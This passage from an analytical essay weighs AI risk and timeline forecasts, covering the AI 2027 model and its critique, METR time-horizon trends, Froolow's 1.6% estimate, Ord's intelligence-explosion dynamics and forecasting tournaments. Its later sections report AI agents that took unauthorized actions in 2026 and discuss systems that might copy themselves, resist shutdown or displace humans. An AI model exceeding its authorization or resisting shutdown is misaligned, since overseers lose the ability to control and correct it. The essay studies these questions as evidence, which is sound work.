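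The simpler of the model's two methods extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do the tasks that the system completes at a given success rate. In early 2025, the horizon for an 80% success rate was about 15 minutes. Horizons had been doubling every few months, and the forecasters had to decide how the doublings would continue.

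The forecasters allowed for three patterns of growth. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes equally long. Under superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and under subexponential growth, each takes 10% more. The forecasters gave 45% weight to exponential growth, 45% to superexponential growth and 10% to subexponential growth. They chose these weights by judgment and did not update them by any formula.

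A stripped-down calculation shows how much rides on the choice. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years. From 15 minutes, this takes a little over 16 doublings (at 2,000 working hours a year). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the model's median, the waits are:

| Growth shape | Weight | Time to a ten-year horizon |
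|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 45% | 3.1 years |
| Exponential | 45% | 6.1 years |
| Subexponential | 10% | 14.0 years |

In this version the probability of a superhuman coder within five years equals the weight on superexponential growth, so two people who gave that shape 20% and 80% would report probabilities of 20% and 80%. The probability depended less strongly on the weight in the real model, because that model drew the other quantities from probability distributions and allowed AI to speed up AI research under every shape.

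### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. The forecasters, titotal argued, had put a large weight on the superexponential curve without good theoretical reasons or a good fit to past data. The curve has a strange property, too. When each doubling takes a fixed fraction d of the time of the one before, infinitely many doublings take a finite time,

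t₁ / (1 − d)

where t₁ is the length of the first. With 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The original version also fixed the 10% reduction exactly, although the result depends heavily on it.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data. Both grew faster than exponentially and both matched the past about equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other was still at a few months. Whether trend data can favor one growth shape over another is a separate question, but these data plainly could not choose between those two.

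AI Futures Project's full answer, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, gives the group's view as of December 2025. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data and that their thinking about superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but they concluded that they should have given such growth more than 45% weight.

They had two reasons. The first is that an AI system able to do every task humans can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon by definition. The horizon can reach infinity with finite computing power and algorithmic progress only if it grows faster than exponentially at some point. The second is that very long tasks mostly call for the same skills, such as planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should require less new ability than going from one minute to two. They replied that anyone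 who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, since doublings get easier as systems become more capable.

That last reply seems right. The argument from infinite horizons is weaker support for the weight, because it concerns where the curve ends, while the forecast depends on when the curve starts to bend. AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end, though it thinks this unlikely. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. Suppose the doublings in the stripped-down calculation stay at 4.5 months until the horizon reaches one month, and only then shorten by 10% each time. Reaching a ten-year horizon then takes 5.5 years, much closer to the exponential result of 6.1 years than to the superexponential result of 3.1 years. So being 90% sure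 that growth will eventually be superexponential does not by itself justify putting 90% on the model's superexponential curve, which bends from the first doubling.

The forecasters said they based the weight more on conceptual arguments than on the recent speedup in METR's trend, which they called weak evidence. They did not count subexponential growth's poor fit to past data strongly against it, because the data points were few and noisy.

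The critique changed the forecast mostly by exposing errors in the rest of the model. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, along with a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A bug titotal found in how the code handled AI's effect on the speed of research accounted for nine months of the delay. The bug affected the results under every growth shape, so no choice of weights would have avoided it.

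### The model after 2025

The group's next model replaces the three separate shapes with one parameter, d, the factor by which each doubling gets harder or easier. Growth is superexponential if d is below 1, exponential if d is 1, and subexponential if d is above 1. Lifland's median for d is 0.92. A parameter prior on d has therefore replaced the prior weights on the three shapes, which makes the model more flexible, but a person still has to supply that prior.

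Lifland tried to check his choice by estimating how hard different doublings would be before working out what the estimates implied for d. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave a d of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. He thought this evidence was not very strong, but substantial compared with the little else available. He set the 0.7 aside partly because it fits past data badly. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months if d is 0.93 and after 15 months if d is 0.7.

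AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before that point. The forecast still depends heavily on the growth factor. When one reader set it to 1, so that horizons grow exponentially with effective computing power, the model predicted no automated coder until 2042.

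Data have also changed the forecast's estimate of the current doubling time. In December 2025 the group's median was about 5.5 to 6 months. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 4 to 4.5 months. If d stays at 0.92, moving from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second shortens the time until horizons become infinite from 72 months to 53 (ignoring any further speedup from AI research). METR's measurements bear directly on the current doubling time, so forecasters can revise it as new systems appear. The measurements bear much less on d, and the date when horizons become infinite was still a topic when Lifland discussed the forecast in August 2026 on *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP.

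### A chain of steps and a risk of 1.6%

Estimates of catastrophe have had even less data to base their weights on. In 2022 the health economist Froolow entered an essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The essay estimated the risk that AGI, once invented, would escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Its headline figure was 1.6%, compared with the Future Fund's 15%.

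Froolow used the structure of a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, in which six things must all happen for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. For instance, it must be hard to make AI systems share human goals, some systems must seek power in harmful ways, and people must fail to stop them. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step. In each of 5,000 simulations, Froolow picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers together.

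About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or more. Froolow explained that one low answer makes the whole product low, and one high answer cannot offset it. Multiplying the survey's typical answers without modelling their uncertainty gave 18.7%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across the simulations.

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes more from this choice of mean than from uncertainty. When the steps are drawn independently, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the ordinary averages, however much the answers vary. For example, if two steps each have an equal chance of an answer of 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their ordinary average is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 12.5%. By the law of total probability, an analyst who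 considers the four results equally likely to be the true risk must put the overall risk at 25%.

Froolow knew that the ordinary average stayed close to the Future Fund's figure, but argued that averages mislead when results are so spread out. That is a fair point about planning, but it does not make 1.6% the probability of a catastrophe. Forecasters use the geometric mean of odds to combine several people's opinions, but most of these 5,000 simulations mixed answers from different people and may not match anyone's opinion.

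Mixing the answers assumes that a person's answer to one step is unrelated to their answers to the others, and Froolow acknowledged that the results are very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose instead that each person gives the same answer, either 10% or 90%, to both the first and second steps. The only products are then 1% and 81%, and the ordinary average rises from 25% to 41%.

### The objection that the model had only one structure

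A commenter replied that the result depended on assuming that catastrophe happens only if every step in a sequence occurs. Some people think instead that humanity avoids catastrophe only if many separate things go right, so any one failure is enough to cause it. The commenter expected the same survey and analysis to give a far higher risk with a model of that kind, and thought that figure would be just as biased. Without much enthusiasm, the commenter suggested building several models, weighting them somehow, perhaps by a survey, and averaging the results.

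Froolow agreed that uncertainty about the structure deserved study but said it would need another essay. Froolow also accepted that the risk of something bad following from the invention of AI was substantially higher than 1.6%, and promised to reword two claims to cover only the contest's scenario. Froolow and the commenter still disagreed about that scenario. Froolow thought a different structure might even lower the risk, for example by making deliberate misuse more likely than loss of control, which was what the commenter had meant throughout.

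The two-step example supports the commenter's claim about structure. If either step alone is enough for a catastrophe, the same individual answers give four equally likely results of 19%, 91%, 91% and 99%. Their ordinary average is 75%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 87.5% instead of 12.5%.

Someone who believes that the overall risk is 10% should arrive at that figure whether the risk is split into a long chain of steps or many separate dangers, by giving each step a high probability and each danger a low one. Davidson made this kind of adjustment when he split AGI into several achievements that researchers must all complete. He held the chance of AGI within a hundred years fixed, and his central forecast for 2036 rose only from 4.2% with one achievement to 6.9% with a hundred. The commenter worried that survey respondents do not adjust, because many stay near 50% or forget to assume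 that the earlier steps have already happened.

In the survey, Froolow also asked for an overall estimate of the risk, and it roughly matched the product of the separate steps. If the chain had pushed people's answers down, their direct estimates should have been higher than the products. This check is weak because the same people answered both kinds of question and may have made their answers agree. Froolow tested only one other structure, which merged some of the steps. This barely changed the 1.6% estimate, but the shorter model was still a chain.

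A wider set of models would almost certainly give a figure higher than 1.6%. If a second model puts the risk at 50%, it needs a weight of only 3% to lift the average above 3%, the level the Future Fund had named as low enough to change its plans. Giving half the weight to a model with no risk at all would lower the average by just 0.8 points. Whether a wider set would also raise the ordinary average of 18.7% depends on which models are added. Equal weight on a model at 50% raises it to 34%, while equal weight on a model at 5% lowers it to 12%. The commenter did not offer a second model with numbers, and Froolow had searched for other structures with explicit probabilities but found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it.

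*Dissolving AI Risk* gave equal weight to every answer to a given question and put 100% of its weight on one model structure. No observation about AI changed either weighting. Using several models has gained support since, notably at the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues.

### Other estimates of catastrophe

The Analytica model of AI existential risk, published in 2023, put Carlsmith's chain of steps into interactive software. Users can enter their own probabilities and immediately see how the estimated risk changes. This makes it easy to see which judgments matter, but the inputs change only when a user edits them.

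In 2023, Freitas-Groff used reference classes to estimate prior probabilities of extinction, which ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of almost 1,700. Weighting the two extremes equally gives an average of 8.3%, while giving the higher one a weight of 10% gives 1.7%. The average therefore depends almost entirely on how relevant the class with the highest probability is, and critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any of the proposed classes is relevant.

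More recently, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) described four ways humanity might survive, all of which must fail for a catastrophe to occur. Scientific barriers or a ban on research may keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. If it does become extremely powerful, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable dangerous systems.

Grossi (2025) examined what indifference implies in this model. Simple arithmetic shows that the answer depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Someone who gives each of the four ways of surviving an even chance of failing, once the earlier ones have failed, gets a 1/16 risk of catastrophe, or 6.25%. Someone who is indifferent between five outcomes, the four kinds of survival and catastrophe, gets 20%. Someone who is indifferent between survival and catastrophe gets 50%. All three could describe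 themselves as having no opinion.

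## Whether current evidence can separate rival models of AI risk

Prior weights would matter less if evidence could lead people who start with different weights to similar conclusions. Part of the dispute about averaging therefore depends on whether rival models of AI risk make clearly different predictions about anything people can observe now. Predictions about capability trends are easier to test, because researchers have far more data on how fast AI systems are improving than on whether those systems will cause a catastrophe.

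### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizons that the AI Futures Project extrapolated come from a set of software tasks. METR times software engineers on each task, and for the 29% of tasks without valid timings it uses an expert's figure. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each system's chance of success to the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write a simple version of the curve as

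log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time in minutes, α is the system's ability, and β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β. For GPT-4, from 2023, it is about 4 minutes.

METR found in its original 2025 study that the time horizons of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The curve used to estimate each horizon does not include release dates, so the method does not assume exponential growth.

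### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its inflection point, and then levels off toward a ceiling. METR had considered a sigmoid and put its inflection point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted one to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and estimated that the inflection point had already passed, on June 6, 2025.

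The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27.4, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so its typical error was about 5 minutes instead of 18. If the errors were normally distributed, the data would be (340 / 27.4)^(15/2), or more than 100 million, times as probable under the fitted sigmoid as under the fitted exponential. An analyst who treated that ratio as a Bayes factor would have dismissed the exponential under almost any prior weights.

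But Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimize errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Scoring both in minutes favors the sigmoid and makes the result depend mostly on the newest systems. Missing GPT-4's 4 minutes by half adds 4 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a horizon of 200 minutes by a tenth adds 400. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter, and both curves were scored on the data they were fitted to. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are not fair and that continued exponential growth is also plausible. They say they wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

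Later measurements count against the sigmoid. Its ceiling is exactly twice its height at the inflection point, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after that point. If the curve were right, no system could have a time horizon much more than twice GPT-5's. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, puts GPT-5 at 214 minutes, so the ceiling would be about 7 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

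The same measurements also count against the original exponential. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes would have given only about 6.5 hours by February 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a system's horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the base language model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step before answering. They prove that multiplying several sigmoids with staggered inflection points gives growth that continues until the last inflection point and then levels off, with newer technologies taking over as older ones mature. Their fit puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026.

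This model and METR's original exponential give similar projections until about July 3, 2026. Both therefore underestimated the systems of early 2026 by similar amounts, so those systems give little reason to prefer either model. Later progress depends on whether researchers find another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Ge and colleagues say only knowledge of the field can answer this question, which leaves the answer to the analyst's prior.

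### Where the measurements run out

METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so its figure of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. That result would have had a probability close to 1 under both a model that predicted a horizon of 30 hours and one that predicted 300, so the Bayes factor between them is also close to 1.

Unfortunately, some of the main growth models diverge only above this limit. The AI Futures Project's exponential and superexponential curves are an example. Suppose both start from GPT-5's 214 minutes with a first doubling of 4.5 months, and each superexponential doubling takes 10% less time than the last:

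| Months after GPT-5 | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.0 hours | 9.1 hours |
| 12 | 23 hours | 27 hours |
| 24 | 144 hours | 537 hours |

The superexponential curve reaches a 16-hour time horizon after 9.2 months, and the exponential curve reaches it after 9.7. That half-month difference is too small to detect with rough measurements of a few systems. After two years the curves differ by a factor of almost four, but METR would need much longer tasks to measure that difference.

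A coming slowdown is just as hard to detect early. On the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. If the ceiling were 160 hours, a horizon of 16 hours would still be growing at 90% of the original rate, and an analyst could easily mistake the curve for an exponential.

Longer tasks would help, but METR's curve may misstate how difficulty grows with task length. It assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

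Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted success better than the straight line on tasks left out of the fitting. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend, but they see no reason to assume that the straight line continues for longer tasks.

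How task difficulty rises with task length affects which growth model the data appear to support. If tasks that take people between a day and a week were about equally hard for AI, a steadily improving system would pass through the whole range quickly, and its time horizon would appear to grow superexponentially. If difficulty rose steeply over the same range, steady improvement would look like a plateau. Researchers would have to check the difficulty of the new tasks before treating a bend in the trend as a change in the pace of progress.

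The evidence has weakened both the view that horizons would level off at about twice their mid-2025 level and the view that they would keep doubling only every seven months. Faster exponential growth, superexponential growth and an S-curve with a much higher ceiling all remain possible, and they lead to very different forecasts for 2030.

### Growth that may or may not become explosive

Some accounts of AI catastrophe depend on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and so on. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines what would have to be true for such a process to run away. A common model is

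dA/dt = k Aʳ

where A is some measure of AI capability and dA/dt is how fast it is growing. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Few people expect this literally, since some limit would intervene first, but the model might describe much of the climb. It also seems to offer a simple test, which is to measure r in current AI research and see whether it is above 1.

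Ord shows that the test depends on assuming that growth follows a power of A. Without that assumption, growth is some unknown function f(A), and the time needed to reach infinite capability is

∫ dA / f(A)

taken from today's level upward without end. Growth is explosive in this sense only if the integral is finite, and its value depends on how f behaves at levels of capability that nobody has reached.

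Rival models can fit all past data equally well and still predict different futures. Suppose capability starts at 1 and follows the equation with r = 2, scaled so that it reaches 100 after 99 months and becomes infinite at month 100. In a rival model, capability follows the same path for 99 months, then grows exponentially at the rate it has reached, so it is 272 at month 100. Even perfect measurements over the first 99 months would give a Bayes factor of exactly 1 between the two models. Toxicologists have the same problem with dose-response curves that match at every dose they can study.

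Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 as some evidence against it. But measurements of AI capability are noisy, and slight differences in f near the borderline can completely change the outcome.

Ord also suggests tracking generation time, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor. Capability can become infinite at a finite date only if generation times shrink toward zero fast enough. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a finite period. If none can be shorter than a month, capability may still grow faster than exponentially, but it stays finite at every date. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, and he suggests that governments could require AI companies to report them. These reports would be more direct evidence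 on the dispute than another data point on METR's chart.

His analysis also weakens one reading of that chart, because an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability only on tasks like those in METR's set. A system could have that and still lack creativity or the ability to learn efficiently. AI could also become dangerous without explosive growth. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, people would have to cope with a decade of change every year, even if the growth curve kept its shape. Settling whether growth will be explosive would therefore leave much of the disagreement about catastrophe unresolved.

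### Forecasting records and views on risk

Forecasters' track records are another possible source of evidence. The late-2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, organized by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, it brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI.

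Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects that include AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more:

| Outcome | AI experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
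|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat each group as a model, every row favors the AI experts, by factors from 2.2 to 3.7. Multiplying the four factors gives a Bayes factor of about 65, which Kass and Raftery would call strong. But multiplying is valid only if the outcomes are independent, and faster progress in language models would raise all four scores together, so the real factor could be much closer to 3.7 than to 65.

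Even a factor of 65 would apply to forecasts of AI progress, and it would support giving more weight to the experts' extinction estimates only if accuracy on such forecasts were linked to those estimates. The institute looked for such a link across all 38 questions, but the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This does not make the risk estimates worthless, since many of the questions had nothing to do with AI and the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, which left little difference in skill to compare. But so far, nobody can use these records to decide whose estimate of catastrophe deserves more weight.

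Two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule would also put the risk of extinction at zero, and its good record is no reason to believe that. The study does support averaging for ordinary forecasts, since the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation.

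### What might change people's minds by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute also searched directly for observations that would bring the two sides closer to agreement. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project from April and May 2023 with 22 participants, whom the organizers chose because they disagreed strongly. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

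The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small movement, since many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments made during the project. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three instead cited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

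The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates as much as possible. Most of the answers were due by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. The institute used the participants' statements about how they would react to calculate that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

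An example in the report, showing how informative a good question was for many participants, helps explain why the expected effect is so small. A skeptic who starts at 1% thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would raise the estimate to 3.37%, a Bayes factor of about 3.5, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. Moving someone from the skeptics' 0.12% to the concerned group's 20% would take a Bayes factor of about 208, which requires more than four independent observations of that strength, all pointing the same way.

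In principle, one question could close a gap completely if both sides agreed on what each answer would imply and disagreed only about which answer was coming. Most cruxes in this project were different, because an answer that would persuade one group often meant little to the other. The concerned participants' best questions were about research on making AI systems share human goals, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

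Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. Neither progress in many AI capabilities nor AI's near-term economic effects was a strong crux of their disagreement. METR's horizons could therefore follow any of the surviving growth curves for several years without doing much to settle it.

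Much of the disagreement was about what would happen later. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause severe harm within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or very low human well-being. The Forecasting Research Institute traces part of the disagreement to broader assumptions. The skeptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct. These assumptions work like prior weights, and no evidence due by 2030 seemed likely to overturn them.

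The project was small, and its 5% figure is based on participants' guesses about how they would react to events. Most of the questions will have answers in 2030, and researchers can then check whether the participants changed their minds as they predicted.

### AI agents that exceeded their authorization

During 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which their agents took actions that no one had authorized. These incidents directly concern control of AI, but they can separate the rival models only if the models assigned them different probabilities.

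*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides two views to compare. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in the first cluster saw AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which people can turn off if it misbehaves. Those in the second saw it as an uncontrollable agent and expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. Someone who held the first view would presumably put the risk of catastrophe much lower.

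But incidents of this kind are likely under both views. Tools malfunction, people give them careless instructions, and a program rewarded for finishing a task may finish it in a way nobody wanted. Suppose the tool view gave a 90% chance that developers would disclose at least one such incident by the end of 2026, and the agent view gave a 99% chance. The Bayes factor would be 1.1 in favor of the agent view, and a reader who started at even odds should now give that view 52%. If both views had given 99%, the incidents would not change the weights, however alarming they were.

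The incidents are strong evidence against the view that they would never happen. They favor the agent view by a factor of about 20 over a model that gave them a 5% chance. They may also justify better safeguards under both views, since a government can require stronger computer security without knowing why an agent broke in.

The details of an incident could be more informative than the fact that it happened. Suppose investigators have a 30% chance under the agent view, and a 2% chance under the tool view, of finding within some period a system that keeps resisting shutdown after its developers have removed every instruction and reward that encouraged resistance. Finding one would favor the agent view by a factor of 15, and finding none would favor the tool view by a factor of 1.4. But without forecasts made in advance, it is easy to describe the same behavior as either a faulty program or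 an early sign of rebellion.

The number of incidents is also a poor measure of the evidence, because it depends on how many agents are in use and how closely developers watch them, and because several incidents may come from one flaw in one system. METR's data contain a mild version of this last problem. If repeated attempts by one AI system at one task were independent, Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% of the sets of attempts to be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%, so the extra attempts provided less information than the same number of independent attempts would have.

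Evidence for the agent view would not directly imply a higher risk of catastrophe, because the risk also depends on how well society responds to dangerous AI, and the participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about that too. For example, an incident that developers notice and stop quickly may raise the estimate of how often agents escape control but lower the estimate of how much damage they do before people react.

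### Language models that agree on 10%

Language models' estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe vary much less than those of AI researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey that put the same question to 1,321 AI researchers, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

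The 241 answers have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, so if they were independent, their average would have a standard error of only 0.3 points. But developers trained the models on overlapping text, which probably included published surveys of experts, and then adjusted them in similar ways. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

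A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If the errors of n estimates all have the same correlation ρ with each other, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent estimates, and even with a correlation of 0.1 they are worth fewer than ten. The narrow spread of the answers cannot rule out a high correlation, because an error that all the models share moves every answer in the same direction and leaves the spread unchanged.

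Agreement among language models, like the incidents, does little to separate the rival risk models. People wrote the training text without knowing whether the true risk was 1%, 10% or 50%, so language models trained on it would probably have given similar answers in each case. The Bayes factors between models A, B and C are therefore close to 1, even though the language models' typical answer matches Model B.

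Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Newer models' estimates also agreed more closely, though this may be because those models share more training data. Kauk considers it possible that capable systems have information about their own abilities that affects their answers, but says the results do not show this.

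Developers could test this by training a model on data that excludes published risk estimates and asking it the same question. Until someone does, an analyst who averages the language models' answers with those from the survey of AI researchers may be counting some of the same opinions twice.
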